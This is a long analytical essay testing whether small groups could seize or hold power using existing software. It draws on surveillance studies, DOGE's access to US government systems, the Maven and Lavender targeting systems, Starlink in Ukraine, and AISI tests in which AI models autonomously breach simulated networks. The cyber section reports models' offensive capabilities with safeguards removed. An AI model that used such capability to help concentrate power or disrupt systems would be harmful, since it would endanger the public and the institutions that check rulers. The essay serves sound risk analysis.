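A country has 100 million people, 10,000 of whom organise opposition. Software flags 99 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags

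10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900 organisers

and

99,990,000 × 0.01 = 999,900 other people.

Fewer than one in a hundred flags is correct. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each flag, reviewing them all takes 168,300 hours, or about 84 person-years. A country of this size could easily afford that, so the errors alone do not make mass screening too expensive, though they do put almost a million innocent people under suspicion.

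The rate of wrong flags matters far more than the proportion of organisers the software finds.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number | Flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 4,999,500 | 0.2% | 417 person-years |
| 1% | 999,900 | 1.0% | 84 person-years |
| 0.1% | 99,990 | 9.0% | 9 person-years |

These figures cover a single pass. If the ministry repeated the whole exercise every month, it would need about 1,010 full-time analysts at the 1 per cent rate. It could reduce the number by checking only new flags, but then it might never recheck a person it had cleared by mistake.

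A ten-minute review doesn't remove all the errors either. If the analysts correctly judge 95 per cent of the people they see, they would confirm 9,405 organisers and 49,995 innocent people, so only about 16 per cent of the confirmed cases would be right. The result could be worse, because an analyst who reads the same misleading record as the software may make the same mistake.

Acting on the results takes much more work than reviewing them. If each arrest occupies four officers for a day, arresting all 59,400 people takes 237,600 officer-days, or about 1,080 officer-years at 220 working days a year. The government also needs places to hold them, guards to staff those places and judges willing to keep them detained, and any of the officers, guards or judges could refuse.

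A government could avoid most of this by choosing a penalty that software can impose. For instance, it might block everyone on the list from buying train tickets without reviewing any cases. Hardly any officials would have to take part, but almost a million people who had done nothing would be unable to travel by train. Some of them might become opponents as a result. Targeted punishment deters people partly because they expect to be safe if they stay out of politics, and wrongly flagging people weakens that expectation.

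The 99 per cent detection rate is also generous. The ministry can only measure it by testing the software on organisers it already knows about, who are probably easier to find than the others. A system that catches 99 per cent of known organisers might catch only half of the unknown ones, and it would still flag just as many innocent people.

### Evasion and hidden opinions

People who know how a surveillance system works can change what it records. An organiser may leave her phone at home, pass messages through a cousin nobody suspects, or hold meetings at funerals. Each of these slows her down, so surveillance can weaken an opposition movement even if it never identifies the leaders. But the longer a system operates, the more time people have to learn how it works. The effect Xu found had disappeared by 2017, which is consistent with this.

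Opinions are harder to observe than movements. Xu draws on the economist Timur Kuran's argument that people conceal their dislike of a government when they expect punishment, so better surveillance may give the ruler worse information about what the population thinks. Suppose 60 per cent of people want the president to go, but only 5 per cent will say so on a phone they believe the police monitor. A ministry that analyses every call could report that the president is popular.

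Citizens make the same mistake about one another. A person may stay home because the streets are quiet, then join a protest after seeing a few thousand others do so. Officers face this problem during a coup, but here the whole population is deciding rather than the army. A government that has suppressed every early sign of discontent can be especially surprised when people show what they think.

Xu argues that rulers can reduce this problem by keeping most repression hidden, since people who do not feel threatened have less reason to pretend. Rulers can publicise a few arrests to deter others and keep quiet about the rest. But deterrence depends on people knowing that the police are watching, so a ruler cannot have both complete secrecy and complete deterrence.

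Two studies examine how people react when they learn about state surveillance or its purpose. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, used a survey experiment and 50 interviews to study emotional reactions to information about digital control that an authoritarian state has largely concealed. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran two survey experiments with over 2,000 respondents in China. They studied four increasingly intrusive measures, including cameras in public places, and whether awareness of the state's intention to control people affected acceptance.

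These experiments address whether surveillance itself can create opposition, which the studies of arrests and protests leave out. They are not direct evidence about protest, because a person who dislikes a camera may still do nothing about it. Respondents in an autocracy may also be careful about what they tell a researcher because they worry about being monitored.

### Exports of surveillance technology

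A government can buy these systems from abroad instead of developing them. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals among the 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies in their data. They found that a company became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. That increase is from a low level, since 176 deals mean that at most about 2 per cent of the companies exported anything.

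The same contracts helped companies develop new products. Within two years, a company with such a contract had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Some were for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues conclude that unrest can lead to police purchases, and that these purchases pay for better software, which the police and foreign buyers can then use. Their evidence for the domestic part of this cycle is much stronger than for any effect abroad.

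Countries other than China also supply surveillance technology. The export records used in the study, from a collection by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, span 75 countries. They include a Huawei city-surveillance system in Laos, German security equipment for a bridge linking Hong Kong to the mainland, and Israeli technology for Brazil's federal police. China's own Golden Shield used foreign hardware, according to two lawsuits that Chinese political prisoners brought against the American company Cisco.

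An export deal shows that a government bought a system, but not that anyone finished installing it or that it worked there. The researchers found many of the deals in press releases and news reports, so they would have missed secret sales and may have counted some deals that had little effect.

The Chinese results also give a reason to expect smaller effects elsewhere. Cameras without facial recognition did not reduce unrest, and Chinese police had already built databases of residents and identity checks to go with the software. A government that buys the cameras is unlikely to get the same reduction if its records are poor or its police ignore the alerts. Imported equipment also fails the test of exclusive obedience if the supplier can log in remotely, because the government is then not the only one with access.

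### Gaining control and keeping it

The governments in these studies had control before they acquired surveillance. The Chinese Communist Party had ruled for half a century when the Golden Shield began, and the prefectures that bought facial recognition already had police who would act on a match. The Syrian government was trying to hold on to territory it had once ruled. East Germany had a ruling party, a border guard and Soviet backing before the Stasi built its network of informers.

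The evidence shows that surveillance helps rulers keep control, by making arrests easier and probably by reducing some protests, but it does not show that anyone has gained control through surveillance. A group outside government could have the same facial-recognition software as the Heilongjiang police, but it could not send officers to arrest the people it identified.

Even the evidence about keeping control is limited. None of the studies measured how long rulers stayed in office. Syria's government fell in December 2024 even though it had used the internet to find its opponents. Beraja and colleagues state that their findings do not show that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

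The studies also concern opposition among ordinary citizens, but many rulers lose power to people close to them. A president might use the same tools to watch generals and ministers, which could make them more reluctant to conspire. Xu suggests that digital surveillance may lower the risk of a military takeover because rulers would depend less on soldiers to put down protests, but this cannot be tested with the Chinese county data.

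A self-coup falls between gaining and keeping control. The president already holds office and lawfully commands the police, but wants powers that the constitution denies him. He has access to the records, so the evidence from China is more relevant to him than to an outsider. However, he has no assurance that the police will carry out illegal arrests, while Chinese officials could largely take police compliance for granted.

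An assessor can allow for this by putting the question of obedience first. Suppose, as an illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that the police would act on the president's lists, and that surveillance would reduce protests by a quarter if they did. The expected reduction is then

0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125,

or 12.5 per cent. That average describes neither outcome well. Either the police cooperate and protests fall by about a quarter, or they refuse and the president has a list of opponents, a mutinous police force and perhaps a larger protest than before.

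The figure of a quarter may not apply in a democracy. Opposition leaders there usually campaign openly, so a president does not need facial recognition to find them. Newspapers, courts and rival parties can expose the surveillance and try to stop it. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, for example, Congress restricted the government's collection of telephone data. A president attempting a self-coup would want to disable those bodies first, and the studies of surveillance don't estimate his chances of doing so.

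## Testing the political route: small teams inside a government's computers

A president attempting a self-coup could send a few trusted people into the offices that run the state's computers. They could use payment records to see where public money goes, and might be able to withhold some of it. They could use personnel records to identify and contact state employees, and tax and social security records would cover almost everyone else. But access to these records would not give them soldiers or the legal right to give orders. An assessor has to work out how much such a team could do with the computers alone, and how much would depend on the president.

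### Early field studies

In the 1960s many Americans expected computers to lead organisations to collect more intrusive information, merge separate files and share them more widely. The National Academy of Sciences sponsored a three-year project to test these expectations. Its director, Alan Westin, and assistant director, Michael Baker, reported the results in *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972). *Computers and Automation* published a summary in 1973.

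Project staff visited 55 organisations among the most advanced users of computers, including the Social Security Administration, the FBI's crime information centre and Bank of America. More than 1,500 organisations also answered a postal survey. In the overwhelming majority of the 55, computers had not yet had the effects people feared. Organisations had mostly kept their old rules when they moved to computers, and they still kept their most sensitive information on paper. The move did not change who had the right to inspect their own files. Computers did make records more complete and quicker to search, and they expanded exchanges between organisations that already shared data.

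Choosing advanced organisations makes this result stronger, since any large effect should have appeared there first, but the result describes only one moment. Westin and Baker expected sharing to become easier and cheaper during the 1970s, and wanted clear legal limits on it. *Databanks* also attributed the lack of merged files partly to technical obstacles, most of which have since disappeared. A federal advisory committee was more worried in 1973, warning in its chapter *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping* that the effects of computers on record-keeping usually depend on one another and may gather momentum, which a single round of visits could miss.

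*Computers and Politics* (1982), by James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer, examined who gains power when a local government computerises. Their research group at the University of California, Irvine, combined surveys with case studies. *Automated Information Systems and Urban Decision Making*, by Kraemer, Danziger and Dutton, used the group's data from 40 US cities with more than 50,000 people.

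Researchers had predicted that technicians might gain power because few other people understood the machines, or that top managers might gain it because they would know more about what their subordinates were doing. A third prediction was that governments might use computers mainly to serve citizens better. In that case, Kling and Kraemer reasoned in *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, the departments that deal directly with citizens should get more of the computing. *Computers and Politics* found instead that computing mostly strengthened whoever already dominated the local government, a pattern it called *reinforcement politics*. Those in charge could decide which systems to buy and who would use them. Agre (2002) later applied a similar idea to the internet, arguing that people in an institution use new technology for goals and relationships they already have.

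If this theory is right, a small group with no power to begin with should gain little from a government's computers. But testing the theory requires naming the dominant group before the computers change hands. Otherwise, if the mayor gains from a new system, someone can always say that the mayor was dominant all along. Cities also bought their systems gradually, with the agreement of the people who ran them, so the study did not test what happens when a new team suddenly arrives with administrator passwords. That happened in the US government in 2025.

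### The Department of Government Efficiency

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was not a government department despite its name. The order renamed an existing digital service inside the president's own office, set up a temporary organisation within it, and required agencies to form their own DOGE teams. Agency heads had to take all necessary steps to give the service full and prompt access to unclassified records and computer systems. The service's administrator reported to the White House chief of staff. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, led the effort until he left government on 30 May 2025.

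The teams were small. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's staff records, gave 20 people access. The Treasury's payment bureau dealt with two people. The Department of Education had a team of six, only two of whom had access to its systems, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*.

The administration said the teams were there to modernise old technology, cut waste and find fraud. On this view, the president was entitled, as head of the executive branch, to send people to examine its systems. The Treasury told a senator that its team member needed access to assess the integrity of the payment systems. OPM later searched its own logs and found no evidence that anyone from DOGE had exported the plaintiffs' personal information. The government also argued in court that it had since removed the access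 and improved its procedures, so there was nothing left for a judge to correct.

Unions, privacy groups and Democratic senators replied that the teams had received far more access than their work required, in breach of privacy law. Resilience argued in February 2025 that the safeguards relied on promises not to do what was forbidden, and that only a norm had stopped earlier presidents from doing the same. FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access* reports that one lawsuit alleges the government fired staff who protested. No court has ruled on that allegation.

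The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that DOGE had overestimated its savings, according to CBS News' *DOGE's "wall of receipts" riddled with inaccuracies and unsubstantiated claims*. This weakens the claim that the access was worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the stated purpose was false.

### Separating reading, changing and stopping

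People often say that a team "had access" to a system, but this can mean very different things. The assessor should record three abilities separately for each system:

- **Reading** means viewing, searching or copying records.
- **Changing** means altering records or the program that processes them.
- **Stopping** means halting the system, blocking a particular transaction or locking other people out.

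Suppose a team can open a state pension database. If it can only read the records, it can find out where a retired judge lives. If it can change them, it can mark her as dead, and her pension may end automatically. If it can stop the system, it can halt everyone's pension, but that would be the hardest of the three to hide and would anger millions of people at once.

For each ability, the assessor records what the team had permission to do, what it did, and the evidence for both. An administrator may be technically able to delete a database but never do it. Without logs, a lack of evidence that the team used an ability is very weak evidence that it didn't.

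#### Treasury payments

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service handles almost 90 per cent of federal payments, including tax refunds, benefits and salaries. According to GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), one DOGE team member could view, copy and print data in three of the bureau's payment systems between January and February 2025. The bureau also mistakenly gave this employee temporary permission to create, modify and delete data in one of them. GAO found no evidence of changes. It calls its findings on access preliminary.

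IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Under Fire After GAO Audit* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress the access had effectively been "read only". This is consistent with GAO's finding that nobody altered the data, but not with its finding that the access included permission to change data. The assessor would enter "yes, in one system" for permission to change data and "no evidence" for use of that permission.

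A second team member had no direct access but could ask the bureau's staff for any payment data, so an assessor who counted only people with passwords would have missed this employee. The bureau has been unable to list what the employee saw, as senators complained in a letter described in FedScoop's *Senate Democrats press Bessent for answers on DOGE access to Treasury systems*.

The main documented breach was small. The employee with direct access sent colleagues at another agency an unencrypted file about 350 people on a list for foreign aid payments, without approval. FedScoop's *DOGE duo ducked security rules during Treasury stint, GAO finds* reports that bureau officials considered the risk low because the file left out Social Security numbers, addresses and dates of birth. But the bureau's security tools had failed to block it, and a larger file might have left the same way. GAO counted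 only five of 14 selected security controls as implemented. The Treasury inspector general's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) was less critical but also found weaknesses.

#### Personnel records

DOGE's permissions at OPM were much broader. Judge Denise Cote found that 20 people associated with DOGE received access to at least 14 systems between 20 January and 6 March 2025, nearly all of it at administrator level. Most of the systems held personal information, and together they covered tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal employees. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports that OPM's career database administrators temporarily lost their access as the DOGE team's permissions expanded.

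An administrator can usually change records as well as read them. But the evidence in the case concerns the team's permissions, and neither the ruling nor OPM's review established that the team had altered anyone's file. The closest the team came to stopping anything was when the career administrators, who were best placed to notice and correct a problem, lost their access. The agency's own information office removed it, according to internal emails described in Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*.

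The government said the team needed this access to modernise the systems. A former deputy head of information at OPM testified that he had worked on modernisation at two agencies without seeing the personal data. His former superior testified that OPM had granted some access in case the team needed it later, even though OPM could meet a new request within minutes. Cote concluded that the government had shown no real need for the access.

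Career staff also extracted names and email addresses so that OPM could write to the whole federal workforce directly. This let a small team reach every employee, but it did not ensure that they would answer. When OPM emailed employees in February 2025 to ask what they had done in the past week, the heads of several agencies, including the FBI, told their staff to hold off replying.

#### Social Security

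The Social Security Administration (SSA) holds records on nearly everyone in the country. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that a DOGE employee had shared SSA data through a server run by the internet company Cloudflare, which the SSA had not approved for this use. The SSA could not tell what data had been shared or whether they were still on the server.

Charles Borges, formerly the agency's chief data officer, had made the larger allegation that DOGE employees put the records of more than 300 million people at risk by copying a database to a poorly protected cloud server. *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing* (Luhby and Sneed, 2026) reports that the agency denied this. The January filing confirmed that DOGE staff had mishandled data but did not confirm everything Borges said.

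The filing also revealed that a political advocacy group had asked two DOGE members to analyse voter rolls. The group wanted to find fraud and "overturn election results in certain States". One of the two signed a "Voter Data Agreement" on 24 March 2025 as an SSA employee, according to FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows*. The agency said nobody outside the DOGE team had known about the agreement, and it had seen no evidence that the group received any SSA data. It referred the matter to the office that investigates political activity by federal employees.

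#### The completed record

| System | Reading | Changing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury payments | One person could view and copy data in three systems; another could ask staff for it | One person had permission in one system by mistake; GAO found no changes | The same person's deletion rights might have allowed it; no evidence of use |
| Personnel | 20 people had access to at least 14 systems | Nearly all permissions were at administrator level; no established alterations | Career administrators temporarily lost access |
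| Social Security | Team members saw personal records and used an unapproved server | Outside the reported contents of the January 2026 filing | Outside the reported contents of the January 2026 filing |

The evidence is strong for reading but thin for changing and stopping, perhaps partly because some agencies refused to provide it. GAO's *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026) examined six more agencies. Four reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but gave GAO too little information to establish the level of access. The other two did not say which systems the teams could enter. Some agencies cited pending litigation or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it, and one disputed GAO's authority to conduct the audit. GAO rejected these reasons. The assessor should enter "unknown" for all six, because a refusal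 is not evidence of harm or of good conduct.

At the National Labor Relations Board, the DOGE team asked for access to personnel systems, but GAO found no evidence that the team used any of them in the three months GAO examined. A request alone therefore does not prove that a DOGE team gained access.

### Who could reverse the act, and how fast

Nobody can reverse reading. A court can order people to delete their copies, but it has to know that the copies exist, and an official who has memorised a name cannot return it. In the personnel case the plaintiffs are still asking for the deletion of any copies that DOGE members hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). Staff can usually reverse a change if they have a clean backup and a reliable log. If someone has locked them out, they need another administrator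 to let them back in. In both cases the technical work may take only minutes or hours. The total delay is

time to notice + time to obtain an order + time to carry it out.

Suppose a team stops the salaries of a country's senior judges. The judges notice on payday, and a technician could restore the payments in two hours, but the technician's minister supports the team and forbids the repair. The delay then depends almost entirely on how long it takes to get an order from someone else and whether the ministry obeys it.

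The DOGE cases give some idea of how long courts take. Labour groups sued over the Social Security data in February 2025, and Judge Ellen Hollander temporarily restricted access in March. In the personnel case, federal workers and their unions also sued in February, and Cote granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full decision, in June. That was about three months after the 45-day period in which the 20 people had received access. Noticing a problem can take even longer. The SSA discovered the Voter Data Agreement in November 2025, about eight months after the DOGE member signed it, during a review unrelated to the lawsuit.

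A higher court can also undo a quick order. The Supreme Court suspended Hollander's Social Security injunction in June 2025. TRT World's *US Supreme Court allows DOGE to access broad Social Security data* notes that the order was unsigned and that three justices dissented. In April 2026 an appeals court vacated the injunction. MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount* (2026) explains that neither court decided whether the access was lawful. The appeals court also had to use the record from early 2025, which predated the government's corrections to its evidence. Its majority called the later admissions alarming, and a dissenting judge said that the government had given the trial court false information. Courts need accurate facts to supervise a computer system, and here most of those facts had to come from the agency they were supervising.

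By late 2026 the results were mixed. The temporary DOGE organisation had ended on 4 July 2026 under the order that created it, but the renamed digital service continued. On 20 October Cote ruled that OPM had broken the law when it gave DOGE access to the personnel records. According to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, she rejected the argument that the end of the temporary organisation had settled the matter. She had not yet decided on a remedy. As of September, the Treasury's payment bureau had implemented none of GAO's six recommendations.

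Hollander was meanwhile allowing the plaintiffs to gather evidence on whether DOGE had defied her orders (Law360, *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*). A proposed class action over the personnel data was also going ahead in Washington (Foretek, 2026, *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*). The courts could therefore still rule against the government, but the final ruling that the access was unlawful came about 20 months after the first lawsuit over the personnel records.

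### Computers or the president's authority

To find out where the team's power came from, the assessor can ask what would have happened with one of the two removed.

An earlier breach at OPM comes close to a case of computer access without the president's backing. In 2015 the agency disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people. The records were valuable to whoever had them, but no federal employee took orders from the hackers, and the agency began removing the hackers as soon as it found them. In 2025, by contrast, the agency's own officials gave the DOGE team its permissions because the president had told agency heads to provide access.

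The treatment of OPM's career database administrators supports the same conclusion. They knew the systems and had administrator access before the DOGE team arrived. If technical control were enough, they should have been very hard to displace, but they lost their access because the agency's leadership sided with the DOGE team. At the Treasury, the employee without direct access could still obtain data by asking for it, because of their official position.

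This fits reinforcement politics fairly well. The president was already the most powerful person in the executive branch, and access to the computers strengthened his office against the agencies beneath it. It does not fit the prediction that technicians would gain power, since both sides had skilled technicians and the ones with the president's support prevailed.

Without the computers, the president's authority would have taken much longer to use. He could always have asked for the information, but with paper files he would have needed hundreds of clerks to find it, and any of them might have objected. With a database, one person can search all the files in an afternoon.

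The Voter Data Agreement is the best evidence that access can also give people power of their own. One man agreed, without his agency's knowledge, to help a private group challenge election results. As far as the court filing shows, neither the president's order nor the agency's procedures authorised this. If he had matched the voter rolls to Social Security records, he could have produced a list of apparently ineligible voters that outsiders would have struggled to check. The group would still have needed election officials or judges to act on it.

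The case is therefore poor support for the strict claim, but better evidence that an elected president can use a small team to bypass the officials who normally control access to records. It is unclear how much further a president could go in a self-coup, because the officials who cooperated with DOGE were carrying out a published order that the government defended in court with some success, and nobody asked them to stop paying judges or to delete an opposition party from the electoral roll.

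## Testing the military route without autonomous weapons

A president who deletes an opposition party from the electoral roll may face protests by its supporters, and he then needs armed people who will obey him. The strict claim excludes robots that could replace those people, so the assessor has to work out which parts of an army's job existing software can do and how many soldiers the rest requires.

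| Task | What existing software can do | Who still has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Mark possible targets in drone and satellite images | Analysts who check them and commanders who approve them |
| Planning strikes | Rank the available aircraft and guns by distance, time and fuel | Crews who fire |
| Logistics | Predict shortages and schedule deliveries | Drivers, loaders and mechanics |
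| Communications | Route messages and cut users off | Units that act on the messages |
| Cyber operations | Find and exploit weaknesses in networks | A few people who choose the target |
| Holding ground | Warn of movement nearby | Soldiers who stay there |
| Policing cities | Identify suspects | Officers who stop and arrest them |
| Guarding leaders | Check faces at the door | Armed guards within reach of the leader |

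The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) gives a rough idea of how many people work on such tasks. The Air Force deployed 54,955 people for the invasion of Iraq, of whom 3,213, or about 6 per cent, worked in intelligence or command and control. Another 40 per cent worked in logistics and maintenance. Software that did nine-tenths of the intelligence and command work would have cut the total by only about 5 per cent.

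### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented case of software saving military labour is the Maven Smart System, a product of Project Maven, which the US Defense Department founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The system combines images and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition software draws a box around a possible target, and an analyst checks it. The system then lists the weapons that could reach the target, a commander approves the strike, and later images show the damage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the Pentagon's head of AI as saying that staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

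The army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, developed its version in a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the corps used roughly 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which many people consider the most efficient in US military history. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff.

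The two figures behind this apparent 99 per cent cut probably count different things. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force account written during the invasion, describes the cell itself as a team of 25. The larger figure is close to the 1,966 people whom the U.S. Air Force counted in the entire air operations centre on 21 March 2003. Probasco cites no source for the comparison, but the larger figure most likely comes from that count. The centre's staff also planned the rest of the air war, which involved more than 41,000 flights in 30 days.

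Comparing the two cells gives a reduction from 25 people to 20. The real reduction is probably larger, because the 2003 cell relied on colleagues elsewhere in the centre to collect and interpret intelligence, and Maven now does part of their work. Nobody has published a figure for how many of those colleagues an army could do without.

The corps was also firing at practice targets, while the 2003 cell faced an enemy that moved, hid and shot back. Probasco does not say whether matching the cell's performance meant working as fast, hitting as many targets or making as few mistakes. The study was meant to explain how the army bought and developed the software, and it drew on interviews and a visit to one exercise.

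Some of the work had moved outside the cell. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers in exercises and on deployments abroad. When a change in the weather made the image recognition less accurate, soldiers asked the developers to improve it. Soldiers sometimes switched an algorithm off altogether. A group that relied on Maven would therefore need its suppliers' cooperation. The Pentagon could not take that cooperation for granted in its dispute with Anthropic, whose language model Maven used.

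Even a saving of 1,980 people would be only about 0.4 per cent of the 466,985 people the United States and its allies deployed to invade Iraq. In the invented country whose president wanted an illegal extra year in office, automation cut the armed forces from 12,000 to 11,500, or by about 4 per cent, and the Maven evidence does not justify a much larger cut.

The United States seems to have used Maven to strike more targets rather than to employ fewer people. CSIS estimates that Maven grew from over 20,000 users in May 2025 to about 80,000 a year later, based on a claim by Palantir, the main contractor, that the number of users doubles every six months. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Over 30 days in 2003, the air operations centre carried out 842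 missions against urgent or moving targets. The two counts cover different kinds of target, so comparing them reveals little about productivity.

The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A school on a former military site was hit on the first day, and Iran says 168 children died there. Army leaders have hoped that Maven will let units make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people made them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, which is little time to find out what a building is now used for.

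### Lavender and the time people spend checking

Israel's war in Gaza had already raised the question of how carefully people check a machine's suggestions. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972, reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants whom it could kill. The report relied on unnamed intelligence officers, whose accounts Fortune (2024) could not verify. According to Fortune, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and its list reached 37,000 people at one point. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was right only about 90 per cent of the time. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one officer says that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

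The army replied that the system's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement to the Guardian, it described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender existed. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still formally made the decision.

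The reported figures suggest that a staff shortage was not why the checks were so brief. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,170 hours, or three person-years, and at a full working day each, about 150 person-years. A large army could staff either. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

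For the strict claim, the more important effect may be that fewer people refuse. An analyst who has spent a day reading about a man knows whether he is a militant or a trade unionist, and may object to killing him. An officer who sees a name and a score has much less reason to object, and the pilot may know only the coordinates. Software could therefore make it easier for a ruler to have opponents killed from a distance, without making anyone more loyal to him.

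But Lavender is poor evidence of what soldiers would do to their compatriots. The officers and pilots were fighting an enemy that had recently attacked Israel. Soldiers facing a crowd in their own capital can see the people they are about to shoot, whatever score a computer has given those people.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Armies also depend on communications that a private company may control. Ukraine's forces came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Musk could therefore affect Ukrainian operations without commanding any troops.

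Accounts differ on exactly how Musk used this position. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near the coast of Russian-occupied Crimea, and that Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet had lost their connection. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and he had refused an emergency request to extend it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

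In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate case. Three unnamed people said Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. By this account, troops lost contact and an attempt to surround Russian forces in the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Whether Musk turned the service off or declined to turn it on matters a good deal for judging his conduct, but less for measuring his power. Even by his own account, a company owner refused a government's request in the middle of a war, and the attack failed. But he only had the power to block, since no Ukrainian unit moved on his orders. Ukraine took Beryslav that November and later attacked the Russian fleet by other means.

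Governments responded by trying to reduce their dependence on one man's decisions. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made the company answerable to a paying government customer. The European Union signed a contract in December 2024 for its own satellite network, which will take years to build. In February 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a register of approved terminals, and SpaceX cut off the unregistered ones at Ukraine's request, many of which Russian troops had been using.

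### What AI adds to cyber operations

A group may be able to break into a network it doesn't own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tests their ability to do this on simulated company networks. The models' results improved rapidly during 2026.

| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
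| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, with industrial controls | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solution by any model, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the later version's results in May. The test networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off an alarm.

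Zero Energy was meant to be much harder, with stronger security and no weaknesses planted for the model to find. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

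Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real network in some ways and may have been harder in others. The simulated network had automated protection, but no security staff to notice the intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off one set of built-in protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

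These results support the argument that AI reduces the number of people needed to cause serious disruption. If a model can do the work of a team of specialists, a plot involves fewer people who might refuse or talk. But AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and it tested them with their safeguards off, so members of the public can't simply rent the same system for $168. For now, the people best placed to use it this way are those who can remove the safeguards, such as some of a developer's own staff.

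That restriction may not last. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, although it could not say whether they would match the latest advances as quickly. Sceptics reply, according to Epoch AI, that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. More recent attacks weaken this reply somewhat. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that attackers using AI have since targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission, and that a hack left some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions down for days.

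### Why disruption is not rule

The people who disrupted the British department's services could not have run the department, just as the hackers who broke into the US personnel office in 2015 could not have run that agency. Ruling a country requires people to do millions of useful things every day, such as paying pensions and hearing court cases. A group that has only stopped this work still has to get people to do it.

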